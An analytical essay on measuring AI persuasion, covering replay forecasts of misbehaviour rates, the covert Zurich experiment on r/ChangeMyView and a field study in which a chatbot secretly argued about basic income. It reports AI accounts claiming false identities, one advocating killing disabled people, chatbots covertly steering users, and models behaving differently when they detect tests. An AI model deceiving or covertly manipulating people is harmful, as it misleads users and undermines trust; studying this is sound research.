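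WildChat was only moderately good at ranking models. For each kind of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their WildChat rates and by their real rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. With five models, moving the third-ranked model to first and swapping the bottom two would give a correlation of 0.6.

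The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour, such as claiming unfinished work is done, that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that these errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with a threefold average error overall, unless a few huge misses strongly affect one figure but not the other. Two of the six, inventing facts and hiding uncertainty, are also ways to mislead someone in an argument.

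These results make r/ChangeMyView look like a poor source for this kind of forecast. Replaying recent ChatGPT logs works because they are close to a random sample of what users will ask next. WildChat is less representative, but it does contain conversations between people and chatbots. On r/ChangeMyView, people argue with one another after a poster invites a challenge, so how often a model uses a tactic there may differ from how often it would as an everyday assistant.

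### The behaviours closest to persuasion

None of the 20 categories is persuasion itself. The table lists the five that seem closest, with the rates per 100,000 replies that Williams and colleagues report. Several other categories also involve misleading the user, but mainly about the model's own work, tools or experiences.

| Category | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
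|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Encouraging unhealthy dependence, or manipulating the user | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | Reinforcing delusional or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | Praising, promoting or helping extremist causes | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presenting doubtful information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |

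Emotional reliance is the category closest to persuasion, and the replay forecast only a third of its actual rate. The forecast was slightly below GPT-5.2's real rate, but the problem became two and a half times as common. In four of the five categories, GPT-5.2's rate would have been a better forecast than the replay. Five categories are too few to show that replay is especially bad at predicting this kind of behaviour, but they give no reason to think it is especially good at it.

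Even a perfect forecast for emotional reliance would predict only how often the model encourages dependence. The grader can label a reply without knowing what the user did next, so a flagged reply may have made someone dependent or merely annoyed them.

### Predicting text and predicting people

The main obstacle to off-policy evaluation is that a log has no outcomes for replies the old system never gave. Deployment Simulation avoids this problem when the outcome is a feature of the text. The tester takes realistic conversations from the log, has the model continue them, and grades the new replies. This method can't show whether a reply would have changed someone's mind, because the person isn't there to react to it.

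OpenAI says the method could simulate "any deployment-time model property". This may well be true, but a user's change of mind isn't a property of the model. Better engineering closed this gap for coding tools because testers can restore a codebase to an earlier state and run a new command on it. It won't close the gap for persuasion, because testers can't return a user to an earlier state of mind and try a new reply.

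A developer could still learn a lot by adding persuasion to the list of categories. Graders could count how often a model argues for a political position without being asked, leaves out the other side's case, flatters the user before disagreeing, or invents a statistic. The developer could forecast these rates before release and check the forecasts afterwards.

For predicting deployed behavior, replaying ordinary chats has an advantage over asking a model to answer a forum post. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it classified 5.4% of real chats, 5.1% of replayed chats and about 99% or more of conventional tests as tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models all did worse on safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant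 difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

The ChangeMyView test prompts a model to write a reply that changes the poster's mind, so it measures how well the model argues on request. Replaying ordinary chats can instead show how often the model tries to persuade people without being asked.

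OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so it would miss rare attempts at manipulation. On a service handling a billion messages a day, a rate below that threshold could still mean thousands of manipulative messages daily.

To estimate the effect of persuasion attempts, a developer would need to know how far each attempt moves users' views, as well as how many attempts there are. Suppose an old model tries to persuade users in 100 of every 100,000 chats and moves each of them by 4 points on a 100-point scale. A new model tries in 300 of every 100,000 chats but moves each user by only 1 point. A replay would correctly show that attempts had tripled, even though the total change had fallen from 400 points to 300.

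In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers looked for a link between how often a model used manipulative tactics and how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Some participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro told to pursue a hidden goal using particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version given only the hidden goal, and a control group read information cards.

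More frequent manipulation didn't consistently predict more success, so developers couldn't reliably infer the effect on users by counting tactics in replayed chats. The results also differed between subjects and between countries, so a developer couldn't take the effect of an attempt measured in, say, British conversations about public policy and apply it to health advice in India.

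## How did AI replies fare when posted live on r/ChangeMyView?

AI replies won deltas roughly three to six times as often as human ones in a live experiment on the forum. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran it from November 2024 to March 2025, posting AI-written comments under new posts without telling anyone. Unlike a replay, the experiment showed how the people who held the views reacted to the AI's own words.

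AI probably did better than people, but the size of its lead is much less certain. The researchers dropped more than half of the posts from their analysis, and they had no randomised comparison with human commenters. After protests they decided not to publish, so the main source for the results is *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract they wrote while the experiment was still running.

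### How the experiment worked

The researchers handled each new post in six steps:

1. An AI model with web search checked whether someone could answer the post using only knowledge from before 2024. If not, they skipped it.
2. They randomly assigned the post to one of three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and readability.
3. In the personalised condition only, another model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.
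4. AI models wrote 16 draft replies. In the generic condition they saw only the post, and in the personalised condition they also saw the guesses about the poster. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the "community aligned" condition, the only writer was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on past delta-winning comments.
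5. An AI judge compared the drafts in a knockout tournament.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of about 15 minutes.

According to the abstract, a researcher reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. But in *do not worry about ethical implications*, Munger quotes what appears to be the study plan, which allowed the review to happen shortly after posting.

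Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts and that Reddit's defences shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their comments from other users. The other 13 remained active.

### The delta rates

| Condition | Replies that won a delta | 95% interval | Multiple of human rate | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
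|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human direct replies | 2.7% | 2–3% | 1 | – | – |

The AI rates come from 478 posts. If the three groups were about the same size, they won roughly 29, 27 and 14 deltas, or 70 in total.

Profiling the posters made no detectable difference. The personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

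Each percentile is the share of individual users who had a lower delta rate than the AI, counting only users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts were those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. About one expert in 28 had a higher delta rate than the generic replies, and about one in four had a higher rate than the community-aligned ones.

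The researchers read far too much into the top percentiles when they described them as approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI. A high rank on a debating forum doesn't show how many people a system could persuade elsewhere, or what it could persuade them of.

### Setting the live result beside the archive score

AI also ranked above most humans in OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, which used old posts from the same forum. GPT-4o, one of the three models behind the generic replies, scored about 80 or higher. But the two tests differ at nearly every step.

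| | OpenAI's archive test | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | Old | New |
| AI reply | Written by the model under test | Best of 16 drafts, according to an AI judge |
| Human replies | Taken from the archive | Direct replies on the live forum |
| Who reacts | Raters | The poster and other forum users |
| Measure of success | A grade from 1 to 5 | A delta |
| Result | Chance that the AI reply gets the higher grade | Share of replies that win a delta |

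No one could have calculated the sixfold ratio from the archive score. Applying OpenAI's formula to the deltas themselves shows why. If one generic AI reply and one human reply are picked at random, only the AI reply wins a delta in 16.8% × 97.3%, or about 16%, of pairs. In about 81% of pairs the two tie, nearly always because neither wins a delta. Counting each tie as half a win gives the AI a score of 57, despite the sixfold ratio.

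If a human reply succeeded half of the time and an AI reply always did, the AI would score 75, although it would be only twice as persuasive. The score depends on how often people change their minds in the first place, so a sixfold advantage can get a lower score than a twofold one.

The Zurich pipeline's tournament between drafts was also an offline test. The researchers posted only the winners, so their results can't show whether the judge ranked the drafts correctly. Occasionally posting a losing draft would have provided some evidence.

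A replay may produce different text from a live system. When Dönmez and Falenska had three older models answer archived posts, nearly all the replies expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". The live comments were more combative. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them and found that 93.3% disagreed with the poster, corrected them or challenged their premises, though 72.6% also conceded something. The comparison is rough because the models, instructions and methods of analysis all differed. But a replay that uses different instructions from the live system may test a different kind of argument.

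### Why did training on past winners do worst?

The community-aligned replies did only about half as well as the generic ones, even though this was the only condition in which the model had trained on successful replies from the archive. This casts some doubt on whether a model can learn persuasion from the archive.

A comment may have won its delta because it was posted early or because its author was well known on the forum. A model that imitates winning comments can copy their wording but not those advantages. Training only on winning comments also doesn't show a model how they differ from losing ones. Meta's AdLlama, by contrast, learned from a predictor trained on pairs of better and worse advertisements, and it beat a model trained only to imitate good ones.

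But the experiment can't show that the training caused the difference, because the generic condition also used Claude and Llama. Perhaps Claude wrote most of the best drafts, and ordinary GPT-4o would have done no better than the fine-tuned version. A fourth condition using only ordinary GPT-4o would have separated the two explanations. The forum's moderators similarly argue in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that using several models for different parts of the research makes the findings harder to trust.

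The 7.8-point gap could also be partly due to chance, because with groups of about 160 posts, its margin of error is roughly 7 points.

### The missing posts

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded 583 of them, or 55%, because someone later deleted the post. This could have biased the measured delta rate, since a poster who found the replies annoying might have deleted the post instead of awarding a delta. The rate would be unaffected if the deleted posts would have yielded deltas as often as the rest.

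The most pessimistic assumption is that every deleted post was a failure. If deletions were spread evenly across the conditions, the generic rate becomes

16.8% × 478 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 7.6%

The personalised rate falls to 8.1% and the community-aligned rate to 4.1%. The generic replies would still have done 2.8 times as well as the human baseline of 2.7%. If the baseline also left out deleted posts, it would need the same correction, which could raise the ratio again.

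Uneven deletions could also have distorted the comparison between conditions. Suppose two conditions each started with 354 posts and received 25 deltas, but 120 posts remained in one and 220 in the other. Their reported rates would be 20.8% and 11.4%, even though the replies had done equally well. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the deletions happened after the AI had replied.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7%, which is much lower than the rate in the abstract. The totals are compatible with the abstract because they cover far more comments. If about 70 of the deltas came from the 478 posts in the abstract, the other 1,305 comments received about 67, a rate of 5%.

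Many of those other comments were probably on deleted posts. Others may have been posted after the researchers wrote the abstract, or from accounts that Reddit had shadow-banned, whose hidden comments could hardly win anything. Jaidka and Ahmed's collection must include some comments from shadow-banned accounts, because it covers 33 accounts. It also covers four forums besides r/ChangeMyView. The 7.7% is therefore a raw figure rather than a better estimate, but it is close to the 6.6% (70 ÷ 1,061) that the pessimistic assumption gives for all three conditions together.

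### Was the comparison with humans fair?

The researchers randomised posts among the three AI conditions, but human commenters chose which posts to answer, so the comparison between AI and people isn't randomised. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the study did not control for bots, trolls or how the forum's reward system works.

The AI also got to choose from 16 drafts, while the human comments went through no such selection. This may not have helped much, because AI judges are poor at predicting which reply will win a delta. Suppose half of the drafts would win a delta 20% of the time and the other half 10%, and the judge picks the better draft in 59% of mixed pairs, about what GPT-5.5's verdicts would achieve on archived replies. After four rounds of pairwise comparison, the winner would be one of the better drafts 67% of the time, which raises the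 delta rate only from 15% to 16.7%. A perfect judge would raise it to 20%, still far too little to explain a sixfold lead.

Invented identities are a bigger problem. The Decoder describes accounts that claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, a former surrogate mother, and various doctors, lawyers and veterans. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI claimed some identity in 42.9% of the comments and appealed to personal experience, which it doesn't have, in 64.7%. They used a language model to label the comments, and found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of the identity labels.

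False identities probably don't explain the whole advantage either, though they could explain a substantial part of it. If 42.9% of the generic replies claimed an identity and the rest won deltas at the human rate of 2.7%, the replies with false identities would have needed a 36% success rate, about twice that of the best condition, to bring the average up to 16.8%. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text, so they couldn't show whether comments with false identities won more often, and the released data don't identify which model or condition produced each comment. The false claims also make the result a poor guide to how persuasive an openly labelled chatbot would be, since it couldn't plausibly claim personal experiences such as having been a surrogate mother.

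The comparison favoured the humans in one way. A human reply counted as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the exchange that followed it, so people got credit for their follow-up arguments. The AI accounts seldom followed up. The 1,532 comments in Jaidka and Ahmed's collection are spread over 1,515 threads.

A more basic problem is that the experiment had no control group of posts without AI replies. Suppose that 24 of every 100 posters would have changed their minds without the AI, which is about the forum's usual rate, and that the AI wins deltas from 17. It has changed no additional minds if all 17 are among those 24, and 17 if none are. The delta rate can't distinguish between these cases, so even this live test didn't measure live persuasive power. The experiment would have come much closer by randomly leaving some eligible posts without an AI reply and comparing how many posters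 in each group awarded a delta to anyone.

Later work gives firmer support for the claim that AI can out-argue people. The contests with human experts that Clark describes come from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations and included world championship debaters. The paper attributes the AI's advantage to how quickly it could supply large amounts of information, which doesn't require a false identity. But the experiments didn't count deltas, so they don't confirm the sixfold ratio.

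### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. They filed an ethics complaint, asked the university for an apology, and asked that the results not be published. The ethics committee had authorised "values based arguments", and the moderators also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

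The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. According to Ho, they said studies with consenting participants can't show how users would react to a bad actor who doesn't announce himself. They also considered the risks small, since people post on the forum to hear arguments against their views.

Critics thought this didn't come close to justifying the deception. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, worried that users would no longer trust that they were talking to people, and the forum may not work without that trust. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators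 rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), said researchers must inform participants of even low risks.

Some details make the researchers' position harder to defend. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt for guessing posters' personal details, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Despite the promised review for harm, one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, according to The Decoder.

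The moderators said that OpenAI had done similar research with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. They were right that this was more ethical, but it couldn't have answered the same question, because OpenAI's raters weren't the posters whose views the replies were meant to change. The Zurich researchers could still have sought consent by asking the moderators to help recruit posters who agreed in advance to take part in an unspecified experiment and learn the details afterwards. Those volunteers might have differed from other posters, and the moderators might still have refused. But the case for overriding consent depended on the value of the findings, and the lack of a comparison group made them much less valuable.

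Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers.

Before the study, the university's ethics committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. After the complaint, the committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but it judged the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The university later distanced itself from the project, telling Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that responsibility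 therefore lay with the researchers.

The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. They removed the abstract from public view, though Retraction Watch kept a copy. Outsiders can still read many of the AI's comments, but without a full paper they can't check how many posts each condition lost or which replies the profiling affected.

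## Did replayed chats predict who would be persuaded in everyday chatbot use?

Replayed chats predicted fairly well who would hear the most persuasion, but not whose attitudes would change. The evidence comes from an eight-week field experiment in which Velez and colleagues hid arguments about a policy inside an ordinary chatbot. Their experiment had a randomly chosen comparison group, unlike the Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView, so they could measure how much the persuasion itself changed people's attitudes.

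### How the experiment worked

The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The 4,423 people who enrolled spent four weeks getting used to it. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- 1,422 people had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone.
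- 1,106 people had the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people had the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then, during the final survey, one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The secret instructions told the chatbot to add a sentence or two about basic income when a conversation turned to subjects like jobs, taxes or automation, but at most once per conversation and only where it would seem natural. The chatbot was to argue against basic income with supporters and for it with opponents.

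Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have settled views on it and it connects to many everyday subjects. They paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject. In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about basic income before and after a short chat, which was about autumn for people outside the open-persuasion group.

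| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no detectable effect at any point and no sign that one was building.

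### The replays overestimated how often the topic would come up

Velez and colleagues used replay to write the secret instructions. They took the opening messages of real chats from the four settling-in weeks, had the chatbot answer them under draft instructions, and counted how often it raised basic income. Under the first draft, it did so in 8 of 40 conversations when arguing for the policy, but only 2 of 40 when arguing against it. The researchers then refined the instructions with a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and tests the result. On 100 new opening messages, the chatbot using the final version raised basic income in 30% of conversations when arguing for it and 23% when arguing against it.

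At those rates, almost everyone should have met the message within days. If every conversation had the same independent chance of including it, the share of people meeting it within ten conversations would be

arguing for: 1 − 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 97%

arguing against: 1 − 0.77¹⁰ ≈ 93%

The actual figures after the first week were 29% and 16%. Over the whole period, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly every treated participant to encounter at least one mention. They don't explain this expectation, but the replay results would have made it reasonable.

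The error most likely arose because the replayed chats weren't typical. During the settling-in weeks, the researchers paid participants to complete tasks such as researching economic data and fact-checking political claims. These tasks give a chatbot far more chances to mention basic income than a request for a recipe does. In the live system, another AI model also removed closing paragraphs that raised the subject awkwardly.

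An average rate also doesn't show how unevenly the openings were spread across people. About 21% of the covert group encountered the message in the first week. If everyone had had the same 21% chance every week, 69% would have encountered it by the end of five weeks, but only about a third did. Some people seem to have kept giving the chatbot openings while others never did.

The researchers responded by adding an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggesting economic topics on the home page, in all three groups. Over the remaining three weeks, the share of the covert group that had encountered the message rose to 60%. Velez and colleagues estimate that it would have taken another 11 weeks to reach 60% without these changes.

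### Predicting who would hear the argument

The researchers also used replay to make a prediction about each person. They replayed the first four turns of that person's chats from the settling-in weeks under the instructions for their assigned side, and calculated how often the chatbot would have argued about basic income.

These predictions helped identify who would have more persuasive conversations. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. That is 2.4 times as many (95% interval 1.9 to 3.0).

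But covert persuasion didn't work any better on people with more predicted openings. For each standard deviation increase in predicted openings, the effect on attitudes changed by −0.003 SD, with a standard error of 0.021.

This null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment had little chance of detecting a realistic difference. The covert group averaged 1.21 persuasive conversations per person and moved by 0.034 SD, or about 0.028 SD per conversation. The top third had 1.09 more conversations than the bottom third, so we'd expect them to move about 0.03 SD further. If the predictions roughly follow a bell curve, that is about 0.014 SD for each standard deviation of predicted openings, which is less than the standard error.

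The result does rule out a much stronger relationship. If each extra covert conversation had been as persuasive as the open one, the top third would have moved about 0.39 SD further than the bottom third. That is about 0.18 SD per standard deviation of predicted openings, far above the 95% interval's upper limit of 0.038.

The openings weren't random either. People who often ask a chatbot about jobs and taxes may have firmer opinions about basic income, and this could cancel out the effect of hearing more arguments.

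The researchers departed from their registered plan in two ways. They replayed only the first four turns instead of every turn. They had also planned to check that the predictions separated high-exposure from low-exposure people before exporting any attitude data. Instead, they ran this check about eleven hours after the final survey opened, when they had already seen preliminary results. The delay probably made little difference, since the check used only chat logs.

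A larger limitation is that the replay ranked people, while developers usually want to rank models. The experiment didn't test whether replay scores can predict which model is more persuasive. Everyone in the covert group had the same instructions except for the side argued, and participants chose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The replay also counted only whether an argument would appear, not how convincing it was. The experiment therefore shows that replay can help predict who will encounter a message, at least for one issue and one set of instructions.

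### Why was the covert effect ten times smaller?

Rare exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than the 60% above mainly because it leaves out conversations in which the chatbot mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side.) If those conversations had worked as well as the open one, the average effect across the group would have been

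0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD

The real effect was 0.034, about a fifth of that. Exposure therefore explains a factor of about two of the tenfold gap, and something else explains the remaining factor of five.

Velez and colleagues also did the calculation in reverse. If the secret instructions affected only people who had a persuasive conversation, dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives the average effect on those people, which they estimate at 0.068 SD, with an interval from zero to 0.136.

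Timing probably explains some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas people in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks before the survey. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before they finished the survey, the estimated effect on those who had a persuasive conversation was 0.14 SD. Taken at face value, the estimates divide the gap into three parts of similar size.

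| | Effect (SD) | Times smaller than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 | – |
| Covert persuasion, people who received it and had a recent opening | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| Covert persuasion, everyone who received it | 0.068 | 2.1 |
| Covert persuasion, whole group | 0.034 | 2.0 |

The second row is shaky. It comes from an unplanned analysis of a quarter of the respondents, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else. Its standard error is 0.05, so the true split between timing and a weaker message could be quite different.

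Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else is a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

The number of words can't be the whole explanation, though. People who had any persuasive conversations averaged about 2.7 of them, or roughly 150 words, 70% as many as in the open chat. But they didn't have an exchange about the policy itself. Someone who asks for help with a budget and gets an aside about basic income has no particular reason to think about the policy, let alone raise an objection the chatbot could answer.

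An earlier test on the same platform supports this explanation. During the settling-in weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one, so covert persuasion can have a sizeable effect when people are already discussing the subject. The effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and was too small to detect by nine weeks.

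In a separate survey experiment, one conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, so the problem wasn't that the models were too weak to persuade people.

### What the strongest survey experiments add

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of their contest between AI and expert persuaders, provides the best evidence of how persuasive AI can be when it has someone's full attention. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated their agreement again. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

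| Persuader | Shift (points) |
|---|---|
| AI | 13.9 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters, before coaching | 8.3 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers held it to human speed and message length, and under those limits coached debaters could tie with it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This fits the weak result for covert persuasion, because a chatbot can't make that many claims in two sentences.

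A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. They list other barriers to using AI's persuasive ability at scale, including platforms' identity checks and the possibility that people will learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-written, though they say evidence for such a backlash is weak so far.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, most of the effect had faded. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on AI persuasion, describes an everyday example, in which a colleague came to the writer's office to argue, left in agreement, and decided back at his own desk that he had been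 talked into it.

Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect only at its peak, so we don't know whether the tenfold gap would last. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the AI's did in Britain, it would fall to about 0.05 SD. The covert effect might have faded further by then too.

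AI can also change what people do. After talking to an AI, participants gave Save the Children 21.3 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than the comparison group did. Those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 points more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed attitudes the most did not produce the most signatures. In the second study, instructing the AI to give information about the issue changed attitudes the most but ranked last of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

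The researchers found almost no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing (0.05 in one study and 0.18 in the other). But the studies had only 15 and 8 conditions, so the true correlations could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive.

The effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Velez and colleagues' chatbot always argued against the user's existing view, and they measured only attitudes. So the 0.034 figure is very weak evidence of whether a chatbot that quietly encouraged people to act on views they already held would do better or worse than theirs.

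### How often do people talk to chatbots about politics?

Political conversations with chatbots are fairly rare. In the last week of September 2026, about six weeks before the US midterm elections, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%. The much broader category of politics, public policy and social issues made up 5.75%.

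About 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' own platform concerned the midterms. Immigration accounted for 0.3% and abortion for 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. A chatbot with secret instructions about abortion would have had far fewer chances to act on them than one with instructions about basic income.

Even if only a small share of conversations concern an election, many people can have at least one. If that share is 0.51% and these conversations are spread evenly among users, someone who has 80 conversations over eight weeks has about a 34% chance of having at least one about the election. The spread is almost certainly uneven, and Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics tend to be the most engaged, whose minds are the hardest to change.

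Inviting strangers to talk about politics also works poorly. Only 73 of the 8,000 people shown a Yale team's Facebook advertisement held at least two rounds of conversation with the team's AI, according to Huxiu's summary of Science's online news feature *AI chatbots are becoming experts at changing people's minds. What's their secret?* This appears to be Chen and colleagues' one-dollar advertisement, which also produced 73 conversations.

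Huxiu's writer may be right that most people couldn't be bothered, but the 8,000 probably include people who scrolled past without reading. The test measures how hard it is to start a conversation through a stranger's advertisement, which is a different problem from steering a conversation someone has already opened with a chatbot they use every day. Velez and colleagues got an even lower response when they recruited by email, with fewer than one in a thousand of the people they invited enrolling.

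### Do laboratory tests overstate the risk?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that they do. In his view, experiments are persuasion on easy mode, because participants volunteer their attention and are willing to read long arguments. If AI were as powerful outside the laboratory, he thinks, we should be able to see the results by now. He offers three main pieces of evidence that we can't:

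- One campaign in the 2026 midterms used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.
- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.
- In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread.

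The texting figures are the most useful, because they concern the kind of conversation the experiments tested. Out of 100,000 voters, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay for an hour. If the chatbot moved those who stayed by 21 percentage points, as the open conversation about basic income did, it would gain roughly 35 to 70 supporters. If it moved everyone who replied by that much, it would gain about 360. These estimates are probably too high, since people's choice of candidate is usually harder to shift than their opinion of an unfamiliar policy.

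The other evidence is much weaker. The failure of an advertisement made with AI is little evidence about the effects of conversations. Polls miss for many reasons, and an effect of a point or less couldn't be detected within a four-point error. The five influence operations date from 2024 or earlier, when models were less capable, and their main problem was that hardly anyone saw the posts.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade but calls this the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The field experiment fits his point about attention well. It fits his point about existing views less well, because the open conversation moved people a long way from the views they already held, though the researchers had chosen the issue because views on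 it were weak.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also doubts that AIs outperform professionals in the real world, but stresses how hard this is to know. He defines persuasion broadly enough to include capturing attention, building relationships and deceiving people. On that definition, failing to get attention is a weakness in the AI's own persuasive ability, and later models might overcome it. Text debates with paid participants wouldn't show that improvement.

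On the other reading, laboratory results show what someone could do once they have people's attention. The field experiment also supports this reading. The open conversation had a large effect on voters recruited by email, most of whom had already used the researchers' chatbot for about three months, so large effects aren't limited to professional survey takers.

A company that runs a chatbot also has some control over how much attention a subject gets, so low exposure is partly a design choice. When Velez and colleagues changed a news digest and a home page, the share of people who had encountered their message nearly doubled within three weeks. The added exposure came from brief mentions rather than long arguments, and the final effect was still tiny.

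Pushing harder can put users off. Even with restrained instructions, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the comparison group to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and slightly less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD), though they sent about as many messages.

The researchers used another replay to estimate how users might react to a pushier chatbot. They took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and generated new replies under the open-persuasion instructions. A reward model trained on people's preferences scored the covert reply higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of the pairs where the new reply mentioned basic income. These scores only estimate which reply users would prefer, so they can't show how many users would leave.

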